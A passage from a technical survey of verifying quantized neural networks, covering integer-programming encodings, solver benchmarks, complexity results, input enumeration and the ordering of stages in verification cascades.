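An 8-bit neuron with outputs from 0 to 255 needs 256 binary variables in this encoding, but interval bounds remove many of them. If a neuron can only output 3 to 9, seven variables are enough. On a 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, the bounds removed 84.6% of the binary variables when pixels could change by one step, 59.6% at ten steps and 22.1% at 30. At ten steps, the average time on decided images was 43 seconds with the bounds and 169 seconds without them.

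In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (EMSOFT 2022), Mistry, Saha and Biswas model networks that round down and in which each neuron may have its own number of fractional bits. A mixed-integer program can round z/2^F down by using an integer q with q ≤ z/2^F < q + 1. In their worked example, a neuron's sum of 69 is shifted by one place to give 34.5, then rounded down to 34 before clipping and a ReLU. Mistry and colleagues report that their tool decided significantly more cases than bit-vector solvers on most benchmarks and was about ten times faster on the cases that both could decide. Their example clips 8-bit results to between −256 and 255, which is the range of a signed 9-bit number. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so a verifier that copied the wider range would fail to clip values between 128 and 255.

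Huang and colleagues use fewer variables in EQV. They represent the rounded value v as a single integer, with

v − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ v + 0.5 − e,

where e is a small positive number. Clipping takes the larger of v and the lower limit, then the smaller of that result and the upper limit. Each of these choices needs a pair of binary variables, of which exactly one is 1, and constraints with a large M. The number of variables no longer depends on the number of values a neuron can output.

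Integer programming solvers do not usually accept a strict inequality such as y < v + 0.5, so both QVIP and EQV subtract the small number e from the limit. If the multiplier is 0.04 and nothing else shifts y by a fraction, y moves in steps of 0.04 and never comes closer than 0.02 to a tie, so any e up to 0.02 is correct. If e is too large, a value just below the tie cannot be rounded to either v or v + 1. The program then has no solution for an input that the device accepts, so the solver may miss a counterexample and report "robust".

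With other multipliers, a neuron with 100,000 possible sums may well produce a value within 0.00001 of a tie, and solvers commonly tolerate errors of around 0.000001. The verifier can find the smallest gap by checking every sum in the neuron's interval. It can also set e to 0 instead, which lets an exact tie round either way. Apart from the solver's own errors, this is sound for any rule that rounds to the nearest integer, but it can produce spurious candidates. If the example's device rounded ties to even, the solver could still return (1, 0) at c = 1.25, and the bit-exact run would reject it.

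These formulas include one rounding step. For hardware that multiplies, rounds, shifts and rounds again, the integer program needs a second integer variable and a second pair of inequalities for each neuron.

### What the solve rates depend on

Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP and the bit-vector tool by Henzinger and colleagues on the same 6-bit networks for up to two hours per image. The table gives the percentage of images each tool decided, for different limits on how many steps a pixel may change. QVIP used 28 threads, while the bit-vector tool can use only one.

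| Network | Tool | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues' MNIST network | Bit-vectors | 100 | 93.9 | 72.9 | 54.6 |
| | QVIP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Henzinger and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network | Bit-vectors | 87.4 | 81.1 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| | QVIP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.7 |
| One hidden layer of 100 | Bit-vectors | 83.7 | 22 | 4.2 | 0 |
| | QVIP | 100 | 97 | 96.9 | 87.9 |
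| Hidden layers of 64 and 32 | Bit-vectors | 42 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | QVIP | 100 | 95.9 | 50 | 24.5 |

QVIP outperforms the bit-vector tool even with one thread. In single-threaded runs, it still decided 80.8% of images at four steps on the network with 100 hidden neurons. On the first network at two steps, it took less than two seconds in total for the images the bit-vector tool could decide, compared with that tool's 3,388 seconds.

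QVIP's largest network has 894 neurons, of which 784 are inputs, ten are outputs and only 100 are hidden. The two groups also describe the networks in the first four rows differently. Henzinger and colleagues give hidden layers of 64 and 32, which matches their count of 52,650 parameters, while Zhang and colleagues list a single hidden layer of 64. The tools can still be compared because both analysed the same networks, but the rows are a poor guide to how difficulty grows with network size.

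More bits did not make the problem harder for QVIP. On networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 and pixel changes of up to six steps, it decided 26% of the images at 4 bits, 4% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits. At 8 bits it took half a second on average. The networks had almost the same accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found that those with more bits were more robust, which probably made the proofs easier. The earlier bit-vector solver by Giacobbe and colleagues, by contrast, took far longer at 10 bits than at 6.

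Verification is hardest when the allowed change is close to the largest that the network can withstand. On the 6-bit network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP decided 97% of images at two steps, 61% at six, 28% at ten and 92% at 30. Small perturbation sets are easy to prove safe, and large ones usually contain a counterexample that is easy to find. In between, the smallest margin is close to zero, so the solver needs almost exact bounds to decide.

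Huang and colleagues tested EQV on larger networks, which they trained on MNIST and quantized with PyTorch's default 8-bit scheme. The table gives the percentage of images still undecided after 30 minutes.

| Hidden layers | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 × 100 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| 3 × 100 | 4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |
| 2 × 256 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
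| 2 × 512 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |

Earlier bounds made some of these cases far easier. With a 300-second limit, the integer program alone timed out on 94 of 100 images for a small convolutional network at four steps. With the bounds added, it decided all of them. But on the 1 × 100 network at 12 steps, the bounds increased timeouts from 31 to 36. Adding the gradient search reduced them to 17, because many of these images had counterexamples.

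More time and more processors helped less than the choice of method. On the 2 × 512 network at eight steps, 87 images were undecided after 300 seconds and 82% after 30 minutes. Running the integer program and the interval analysis on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%. QVIP gained much more from threads on hard cases. It took 993 seconds on 11 difficult Fashion-MNIST images with one thread and 48 seconds with 28 threads. On 76 easy images from the same test, one thread was faster. A verifier can therefore start each case on one thread and add more only if the case proves hard.

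EQV's direct comparison with QVIP is hard to interpret. On a network with 100 hidden neurons at eight steps, QVIP failed to decide any of 100 images within 300 seconds, while EQV failed on only two. But in its developers' tests, QVIP decided every image on an 8-bit network of that shape at six and ten steps, in under a second on average. Huang and colleagues warn that the weights and quantization differed between the tools in their comparison, because QVIP does not support PyTorch's scheme. Verification times for two networks of the same shape can differ by a factor of hundreds.

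All of these measurements date from 2020 to 2023 and apply to the versions tested, so current solvers may do better. The measurements still support computing integer interval bounds before calling any of these solvers, and that design choice is unlikely to become outdated.

The solvers also differ in how far a designer can trust a "robust" verdict. A bit-vector solver works with whole numbers and adds no rounding errors. QVIP, EQV and the tool by Mistry and colleagues all use Gurobi, which computes in floating point, so their proofs depend on its tolerances even though the formulas are exact. A designer can reasonably try the integer program first and keep bit-vectors for small networks, unusual arithmetic, or verdicts that need an independent check.

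### How hard the problem is in the worst case

A decision problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Verifying a quantized network fits this description because running the network once on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is real. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. PSPACE contains every decision problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

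Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They suggested that this partly explains why tools for quantized networks handle smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. The theorem assumes that the property may apply bitwise operations such as AND and OR to whole output numbers. It also assumes that the problem states the bit width as an ordinary number, so a few characters can specify a network whose values each have a million bits.

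The proof uses such enormous widths to pack many cases into one number. Suppose a logical formula has two variables that must take every combination of true and false. The number 0011 lists the values of one variable in the four combinations, and 0101 lists the values of the other. A single bitwise AND gives 0001, the result in all four combinations. With k such variables, the property can check all 2^k combinations in one step by using numbers of 2^k bits. The network's inputs supply the values of the remaining variables, with one value of each variable for each combination. Deciding formulas of this kind is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

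Alsmann and colleagues showed in May 2026 how much depends on these assumptions. The table summarises their results together with the earlier one.

| What the problem supplies | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| A network already quantized to its final format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An exact network and a separate fixed-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
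| An exact network and a separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

In the last case, the problem is also PSPACE-complete if the size of the exponent is constant. Otherwise the best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. The difficulty comes from adding two numbers of very different sizes, which requires shifting one of them by a distance that can be exponential.

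Alsmann and colleagues write that the specification language, not quantization, causes the jump to PSPACE. But their table shows that bit-vector properties remain NP-complete for a network that is already quantized, so the jump requires both the richer properties and a width given separately in the problem.

The first row applies to a staged verifier, because the deployed network already has its final 8-bit format and robustness only compares scores, which is a linear property. In the worst case, the problem is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying a real-valued ReLU network. The encoding also contributed to the gap between the tools, since QVIP decided many of the same cases about a hundred times faster than the bit-vector tool by encoding them differently.

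Alsmann and colleagues use an NP-completeness proof that builds a network satisfied only by solutions to a given logical puzzle. The proof needs no weights more precise than 0, 1/2 and 1, so low precision alone does not make the worst case easy. The result concerns how running time grows with network and input size, and does not predict the time for a particular network. A verifier can still answer quickly when the perturbation set is small enough to run every input in it through the network.

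## Enumerating small input spaces

Enumeration means running the deployed network on every input in the perturbation set. Each run is bit-exact, so the verdict accounts for rounding, clipping and ties without encoding them as constraints. The method also works on network types that no solver supports. The time needed to check every input depends on the number of inputs and the speed of the network, not on how close the margins are to zero, so the verifier can estimate it before starting.

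### Counting the inputs

Suppose k integer features can each change by up to r steps in either direction, independently of the others. Each feature then has 2r + 1 possible values, and the input space contains (2r + 1)^k inputs. If the features have different limits, the verifier multiplies the number of possible values for each feature.

Limiting how many features may change requires a different formula for the number of inputs. If at most two of 784 black-or-white pixels may flip, the input set contains the original image, 784 images with one flip and 784 × 783/2 = 306,936 images with two.

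| Permitted changes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 10 features, each by up to one step | 3^10 = 59,049 |
| 7 features, each by up to two steps | 5^7 = 78,125 |
| 4 features, each by up to eight steps | 17^4 = 83,521 |
| 17 binary features, any combination | 2^17 = 131,072 |
| One of 784 grey-scale pixels, to any of 256 values | 1 + 784 × 255 = 199,921 |
| Up to two flips among 784 binary pixels | 307,721 |

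Word substitutions multiply in the same way. A sentence with six replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6^6 = 46,656 versions, including the original. If at most two words may change, only 1 + 30 + 375 = 406 versions remain.

The true count can be smaller than (2r + 1)^k. A pixel already at 0 can't go lower, so with r = 1 it has two possible values instead of three. Ten such pixels give 1,024 images instead of 59,049. Preprocessing can also turn different raw inputs into the same stored integers, and the verifier needs to run each distinct stored input only once. If the device halves pixel values and rounds down, the 17 values from 92 to 108 become nine, and four such pixels give 9^4 = 6,561 distinct inputs instead of 83,521.

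The counting code must not overflow, because a product that wraps round could make an enormous set look small. A 64-bit integer cannot hold 3^41, for example. The verifier can avoid this by stopping the multiplication as soon as the product exceeds the maximum number of inputs it is set to run.

### When enumeration is faster than a solver

Let N be the number of inputs, R the number of evaluations per second, and T the expected solver time in seconds. Enumeration is faster when

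N/R < T.

Enumerating 100,000 inputs takes 0.1 seconds at a million evaluations per second, but 100 seconds at a thousand per second. A limit of 100,000 is therefore only a rule of thumb, and the right limit depends on the network, the hardware and the solver. If the solver needs ten seconds, enumeration is faster for fewer than ten million inputs at the higher rate, or fewer than 10,000 at the lower one.

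The designer should measure R with the code that will do the enumeration, including the time to generate the inputs and compare the scores. A small embedded device may run only a few evaluations a second. A desktop program can run them much faster, but its integer results must match the device's exactly.

T is harder to estimate because a few difficult cases can dominate it. Suppose a solver decides 90% of cases in two seconds and runs to its 600-second limit on the rest. It averages 61.8 seconds and leaves a tenth of the cases undecided. An enumeration that takes 50 seconds would be better here, even though the solver is usually faster. Published averages can understate the difference. *Learning to Split* (2025), a study of rules for choosing splits, counts each ACAS Xu run that timed out as one hour, although the solver would have needed longer to finish.

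### Enumerating the ACAS Xu inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, enumerated the inputs of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's original developers had computed a table of scores for each possible manoeuvre, then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, reducing storage from two gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

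Jia and Rinard add a layer in front of the network to move each sensor reading to the nearest value in the table. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each of the two speeds, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. The layer doesn't change the network's scores at these inputs, so the network needs no retraining. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective collision-avoidance advice.

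They could not obtain the training data for the original networks, so they adapted an open-source version of the system and trained two networks. The smaller has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the larger has seven of 100. Their outputs matched the table's recommended action on 96.87% and 98.54% of its entries, respectively.

The test used property 9, which requires a "strong left" turn when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advice was "weak right". Jia and Rinard chose it because it usually takes verifiers the longest and because the other properties involve inputs outside their table. They compared enumeration with ReluVal, the older input-splitting tool. The results table gives times in seconds.

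| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 | 171.239 |
| Enumeration, 60 states for property 9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 states | 0.384 | 0.866 |

Running the larger network on the 60 states was about 86,000 times faster than ReluVal, and running it on all the states was about 200 times faster. On the smaller network, the full run took a little over half as long as ReluVal. The stored outputs from a full run can also be used to check any number of properties of single inputs. The extra layer added about 2% to the running time.

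According to Jia and Rinard, enumeration used one processor core while ReluVal used several. But the larger network needs about 61,000 multiplications per state, so finishing in 0.866 seconds would require about 60 billion multiplications a second. That seems too fast for one core of the processor they used, and some of the work may have run in parallel.

The set of 60 states is also incomplete. It contains only the table entries inside the property's input limits, but a reading inside the limits can round to an entry outside them. For example, the angle to the intruder may be as low as −0.4 radians, and the nearest table value is −0.471. Jia and Rinard's definition requires the verifier to include every entry that a permitted reading can reach, which gives three values for that angle instead of two and at least 90 states in total. The extra states add little running time, and the full run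 covers them, but a verifier that ran only the 60 could miss a violation.

ReluVal and enumeration also analyse different networks. ReluVal covers every real-valued input in the region for the network without the extra layer, while enumeration covers only the network with the layer. If the aircraft runs the network without the layer, the 860,672 results prove nothing about readings between the table values.

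ReluVal dates from 2018, and newer solvers are much faster on ACAS Xu. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per problem on the original networks, which have 300 neurons each. Three tools decided all 186 problems. One of them, nnenum, usually took one to three seconds, including about 0.9 seconds of start-up time, but needed about a minute on a few problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took six to nine seconds, including about six seconds of start-up time.

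The networks and machines differ from those of Jia and Rinard, so these times allow only a rough comparison. After start-up, a current solver may settle one property in about the time a full enumeration takes. Enumeration is still far faster if only a few dozen states matter, or if one full run can settle many properties. The factor of 86,000 depends on an old solver and a very small set of states.

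In a floating-point network, running many inputs together during enumeration may change the order of the additions, so the results can differ slightly from those of the deployed code, which processes one input at a time.

### Running the inputs efficiently

Batching means passing many inputs through the network together. The processor reads the weights once for the whole batch and spends less time starting operations. This can make evaluation much faster. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the run of 60 states averaged about 30,000 evaluations a second, while the full run reached 2.2 million on the smaller network and about a million on the larger one.

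The verifier can number the inputs from 0 to N − 1 and compute each one from its number, so it can build a batch without storing a list of all the inputs. With ten features that each have three values, it writes the number in base 3, and each digit gives the value of one feature. Several machines can take separate ranges of numbers, and the verifier can confirm that together they covered every input exactly once.

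The verifier can also avoid repeating most of the first layer's multiplications for each input. In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs, a full evaluation takes 52,544 multiplications, 50,176 of them in the first layer. If only ten pixels vary, the other 774 always contribute the same amount to each first-layer sum, so the verifier computes that part once. Each input then needs 640 multiplications in the first layer and 3,008 in total, about 17 times fewer than a full evaluation.

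Two small tables remove the remaining multiplications from that layer. If each of the ten pixels has three values, each group of five has 3^5 = 243 combinations. The verifier stores each combination's contribution to the 64 sums, one table per group, and includes the fixed part in one of the tables. It gets the first-layer sums for any of the 59,049 inputs by adding one entry from each table. This is exact for integer sums that do not overflow. If the hardware caps sums at a limit, the verifier has to follow the device's order of additions instead.

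Rounding and clipping can further reduce the computation, because different inputs may lead to the same hidden values. In the two-input example, the nine inputs produce four different pairs (g1, g2): (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the output layer needs to run only four times. In a wide network, most hidden vectors will probably be different, and looking for repeats may take longer than running the later layers.

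If the verifier needs only a verdict, it can stop at the first violation. Suppose K of the N inputs are violations and the verifier runs the inputs in random order. The K violations divide the N − K correct inputs into K + 1 groups, some of which may be empty, with an average size of (N − K)/(K + 1). The verifier has to run the first group and then one violation, so on average it finds the first violation after

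(N + 1)/(K + 1)

evaluations.

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice, then let two of the measurements each take any of 33 values. Of the resulting 1,089 inputs, one network misclassified 12 and the other 273. A random search would find the first violation after about 84 evaluations on average in the first network and four in the second. In a fixed order, the first network's 12 violations could all come last, and the verifier would evaluate 1,077 correctly classified inputs before reaching one.

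Early stopping does not shorten a proof of robustness, because the verifier must still run every input. If it stops after 99% of them without finding a violation, the remaining 1% could still contain one, so the verdict is "unknown".

Random order makes it harder to reuse earlier sums by changing one feature at a time, but it works with the two tables, since any pair of entries is equally easy to add. Batches delay stopping slightly, because the verifier checks the results only when a batch finishes. It can start with small batches to find common violations early and then increase their size.

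### Small boxes inside a larger search

When an input set is too large to enumerate, the verifier may still be able to enumerate parts of it. If branch and bound reaches a box with few enough inputs, it can check every input in that box instead of dividing it again.

The break-even rule also applies to each box. If computing one bound takes a millisecond and the network evaluates a million inputs a second, one bound takes as long as 1,000 evaluations. Splitting a box requires at least two more bounds, so evaluating every input is faster for any box with fewer than 2,000 inputs. The verifier can combine the inputs of many small boxes in one batch.

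If twelve features can each move by up to two steps in either direction, there are 5^12, or about 244 million, combinations. Evaluating them all would take about four minutes at a million inputs per second. If integer interval bounds prove 99% of the set safe, the remaining 2.4 million inputs take 2.4 seconds.

This works best when the verifier splits the ranges of the inputs. If it splits on the signs of neurons, each case has a slanted boundary, and the boxes around different cases may overlap. The verifier then has to keep track of which inputs it has already run, or run some of them more than once.

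Combining the methods helps little when every pixel in an image may change. With three values per pixel, the search would have to fix 774 of the 784 pixels to reduce a box to 59,049 images, and there would be far too many such boxes to enumerate.

### Rotated images

Some image transformations can change every pixel but have only one or two parameters. A rotation, for example, depends only on its angle. The angle is a real number, but the rotated image has integer coordinates and pixel values, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same image.

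*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that makes enumeration possible for image transformations. It divides a transformation's possible parameter values into groups that each produce a single image, then tests one value from each group. For a 299 × 299 image rotated by up to two degrees either way, it needs to test at most 95,496 angles. The paper shows that for many common transformations, the number of values to test grows no faster than the cube of the image size.

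The groups do not depend on the network, so VeriVis can test a classifier without access to its weights. Pei and colleagues used it to check twelve properties on ten neural networks and five commercial image-recognition services. It verified an average of 31.7% of the test images and found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods.

There are close to 100,000 angles, but the images are much larger than the inputs in the ACAS Xu study. Checking every rotation of one original image would take about 95 seconds at a thousand images a second, and more than two and a half hours with an online service that accepts ten images a second.

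The result also depends on the rotation code, since another program may calculate pixel values differently and produce different images. A real camera turned by one degree also doesn't produce the same pixels as a program that rotates a stored image. Combining transformations multiplies the number of images to test. If each rotated image could also have any of 61 brightness levels, there would be about 5.8 million.

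### Word substitutions and interval bounds

A text classifier usually converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing a word with one of a few permitted substitutes gives a finite set of embeddings. The verifier can either enumerate this set or enclose it in a box and check the box with interval bounds.

The box also contains points that correspond to no permitted word. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network gives a wrong answer exactly when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Both words are safe because their coordinates add up to 1. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), where the sum is 2, so interval bounds cannot prove robustness. Enumeration proves it by running the network on each of the two words.

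Each replaceable word multiplies the running time of enumeration, but not that of interval bounds. Twenty words with five substitutes each have 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, combinations, while interval bounds need only one range for each coordinate of each word. Limiting the number of substitutions can make enumeration feasible again. If at most two of the 20 words may change, there are 1 + 100 + 4,750 = 4,851 sentences.

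In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, replacing a finite set of inputs with a box changes the property being verified. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers paraphrased each sentence in several ways, computed the embeddings and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, not only at those embeddings. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

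Those counterexamples are points in a box and may not correspond to any sentence. Enumerating the rewritten sentences would show whether the classifier fails on any of them, and might well reveal fewer failures. However, the box also covers unlisted sentences whose embeddings fall inside it. A designer who cares about a fixed list of substitutions should enumerate it where possible, but covering unlisted rewordings requires a continuous region.

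### Models that add up their features

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that compute a separate function of each feature and add the results. If every feature has only a few possible values, checking whether such a model's prediction can change takes polynomial time, whatever functions the model uses, so a verifier does not have to enumerate every combination of values.

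To find the smallest margin, the verifier tries every value of each feature, keeps that feature's lowest contribution, and adds up these minima. Twenty features with five values each take 100 single-feature evaluations, while trying every combination would take 5^20, or about 95 trillion, evaluations. With several classes, the verifier repeats this for each rival class.

This shortcut works only if the features can change independently and the model does not combine them before the final sum. An ordinary network combines its inputs in the first hidden layer, so the shortcut does not apply to it. Bassan and colleagues also show that the shortcut depends on each feature having few possible values. If each feature can take any value in a large integer range and each function is a neural network, the general problem is again computationally hard.

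### Counting violations without running every input

Enumeration can count every violation as well as find the first. The count shows whether a network fails on a few inputs or on a large part of the set, which an ordinary yes-or-no verdict does not. Model counting can produce the same number for much larger sets by using constraints to describe all the inputs that lead to a wrong answer and then counting the solutions.

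VerQ2, a tool by Downing and colleagues, counts the inputs that a quantized network misclassifies. It considers three cases at each hidden neuron: the value is clipped at zero, clipped at the upper limit, or between the two. It rounds the value as the network does. A solver removes combinations of cases that no input can produce, and a counting program counts the misclassified inputs in the remaining combinations. In the worst case, the number of solver calls triples with each neuron.

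Downing and colleagues found that the best way to count solutions depends on how many there are. One method repeatedly asks a solver for a solution and then excludes it, so it needs at least one call per solution. On one set of input limits, this method took 80 seconds, while a counter that does not list the solutions took 0.01 seconds. There were often only a few misclassified inputs, and the first method counted them faster, taking 49 seconds on average compared with 265 for the other counter.

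The main test allowed 11 voice measurements to change in 160 cases. Three of the input sets had between 2.9 and 3.9 billion inputs. The smallest of these three had 2,951,578,112 inputs, which equals 7^8 × 8^3 and suggests that eight measurements had seven possible values and three had eight. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Result from VerQ2 | Cases | VerQ2 | Enumeration, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
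| Exact count, no violations | 114 | 55.51 | 80,820.98 |
| Exact count, some violations | 5 | 73.50 | 90,262.19 |
| Only a limit on the count | 41 | 1,087.67 | 91,522.52 |

When VerQ2 produced an exact count, it was more than a thousand times faster than enumeration. But Downing and colleagues estimated the enumeration time without running it, by multiplying the average time for one input by the number of inputs. If the three sets above are typical, their estimate implies about 40,000 evaluations a second, while Jia and Rinard reported about a million a second on a network with far more neurons than some of these networks.

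At a million inputs per second, enumerating three and a half billion would take about an hour, or about 60 times VerQ2's 55-second average for a fully robust set. Model counting is therefore still faster, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. If VerQ2 also took 55 seconds on smaller sets, the break-even point would be about two million inputs at the slower enumeration rate and 55 million at the faster one.

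In the 41 cases without an exact count, VerQ2 could give only a lower bound on the number of misclassified inputs. In one of them, the bound was 10,179 out of 3.9 billion inputs. That proves a violation, so a verifier that only has to return a verdict could have stopped much earlier.

### Where growth ends the method

Adding features soon makes enumeration impractical. The table assumes that each feature can move by up to one step and that the network evaluates a million inputs a second.

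| Features | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 14.3 million | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 25 | 847 billion | 9.8 days |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the number of features that can be enumerated. A thousand times as many evaluations per second would allow about six more features in the same time.

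The number of inputs determines exactly how much work enumeration takes, but it is a poor guide to how long a solver will take, because solvers do not have to slow down at the same rate as inputs are added. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns logical formulas with between two and 100 true-or-false variables into networks. Trying all 2^100 combinations for a 100-variable formula would take about 40 quadrillion years at a million a second. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 problems in the benchmark.

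### Grids over continuous inputs

If the network accepts real numbers, running it on a grid of inputs proves nothing about the points in between. Consider a network with one input x and the margin

1 − 100 × ReLU(0.02 − |x − 0.15|).

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The margin is 1 at every multiple of 0.1 but −1 at x = 0.15, so a grid with a step of 0.1 misses the violation.

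The grid can support a proof if the verifier also has a bound on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is at least m at every grid point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no input is further than h from the nearest grid point, then the network is robust when m > Lh. In this example, m is 1 and L is 100, so h would have to be less than 0.01 and the grid step less than 0.02. Five inputs between 0 and 1 would need about 345 million grid points at that spacing. The verifier would also have to calculate L from the weights, because evaluating the network at the grid points cannot establish it.

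The problem remains even when the test points are chosen more carefully. SobolBox, which took part in the 2025 competition, spreads its samples evenly over the input region and then searches near the most extreme results. Its developer describes its "robust" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. With no tolerance for near misses, the organisers penalised 55 of its results, including 33 on the SAT ReLU benchmark, where a counterexample may exist only at a particular combination of zeros and ones.

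An input quantization layer like Jia and Rinard's avoids this by making the grid part of the deployed system. The rest of the network then receives only grid values, and enumeration covers all of them. The designer must accept the loss of input detail and ship the same quantization layer that the verifier used.

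## Choosing the order of checks and their time limits

In a staged verifier, a case is one perturbation set on one network. Each stage saves time on the cases it settles and adds time to the rest. The best order therefore depends on how long each stage takes and how many cases it settles that would otherwise reach slower stages. A designer can measure both on a sample of cases.

### The cost of a series of stages

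Suppose the first stage takes t1 seconds per case and settles a share p1 of the cases. The second takes t2 seconds and settles a share p2 of the cases that reach it, and so on. The average time per case is

t1 + (1 − p1)t2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)t3 + …

Each stage's time is multiplied by the share of cases that reach it.

Now suppose the second stage would settle every case that the first one does. Running only the second takes t2, and running both takes t1 + (1 − p1)t2. The first stage saves time only if

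t1 < p1t2.

A one-second check that settles 40% of cases is worth running before a ten-second check, because it saves four seconds on average. Before a two-second check, it saves only 0.8 seconds on average, which is less than the one second it takes to run.

A different rule applies when two stages, A and B, settle different cases. If pA and pB are their shares of all cases, running A first saves pA·tB and running B first saves pB·tA. A should go first if

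tA/pA < tB/pB.

This rule is exact when one stage is a proof method and the other is an attack, since no case is both robust and violated. It also holds when the stages are independent, meaning that A settles the same share of all cases as of the cases B leaves open.

This second rule is usually unsuitable for proof methods because they settle too many of the same cases. Suppose A takes one second and settles 40% of cases, while B takes two seconds and settles 50%, including everything A settles. The ratios of time to fraction settled are 2.5 and 4, so the rule puts A first. But running A, then B on the cases A leaves unsettled, takes 2.2 seconds on average, which is longer than the two seconds B takes alone.

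The safest approach is to run every stage on the same sample of cases and record which cases each stage settles and how long it takes on every case, including those it fails to settle. One to five stages can be chosen from five and ordered in only 325 ways, so a short program can compute the total running time of each arrangement. The program should use the recorded time for each case instead of one average per stage, because the cases that reach a late stage are usually harder than average.

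### Testing the rule on a published cascade

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) run several incomplete verifiers, from least to most computation, and stop when one proves the case. The slow stages use semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimization that can include constraints on products of neuron values, such as a relaxed form of g(g − y) = 0. The unrelaxed equation, together with g ≥ 0 and g ≥ y, exactly defines a ReLU with input y and output g.

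Three versions were tested on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The loosest version leaves out three constraints, the middle one restores one of them, and the full version has them all. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

| SDP version | Proved robust | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 42% | 103.56 |
| Middle | 88% | 152.41 |
| Full | 88% | 328.98 |

Running all three in order should take 103.56 + 0.58 × 152.41 + 0.12 × 328.98 = 231.4 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues report 231.43 minutes, about 30% less than the full version alone takes.

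The loosest version should not be in this series because it saves 0.42 × 152.41 = 64 minutes on average but takes almost 104. Without it, the other two take about 192 minutes. The full version proves nothing that the middle one doesn't, so the middle version alone gives the same 88% in 152 minutes.

Maleki and colleagues also report a faster series that takes 191.96 minutes. It skips a stage if, on a sample, that stage improves the bound by less than a threshold such as 5%. The reported time matches a series that keeps the loosest and middle versions and drops the full one. This test can remove a late stage that adds little, but not an early stage that settles too few cases. When pixels could change by 0.15 or more, the loosest version proved no images robust, yet the reported times still include it. At 0.25, the series of three took 206 minutes, compared with 156 for the full version alone.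 The results table lists this 32% slowdown as a speedup.

The reported times match the formula to within rounding at all four pixel limits, so Maleki and colleagues may have calculated them from the times of the separate stages instead of timing the whole series. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the formula predicts real running times.

Their complete cascade puts an LP-based bound before the SDP stages. The LP proves 42% of the images robust, and the reported time for the LP followed by the full SDP is 190.8 minutes, or 0.58 × 328.98. This figure leaves out the LP's running time, which makes little difference when the next stage takes hours but would matter if that stage took seconds.

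The reported time for the LP followed by all three SDP versions is 134 minutes, or 0.58 × 231.43. This assumes that each SDP version settles the same share of the images left by the LP as it does of all images. If the LP and the loosest SDP instead prove the same 42% of images, the loosest SDP settles none of the remaining ones, and the stage times add up to about 188 minutes.

A method that is looser in theory may still prove cases that a tighter one misses in practice. At a pixel change of 0.25, the LP proved 14% of the images robust, the full SDP proved 22%, and the two together proved 36%, so no image was proved by both. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to the SDP solver often failing to converge.

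These results come from two small MNIST networks of the same shape. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of 50 images. The table lists the same SDP times and success rates for both networks at every pixel limit, so the second set may not be a separate measurement. The results illustrate the running-time formula well but are a poor guide to the time saved on other networks.

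### Passing on only the unproved rivals

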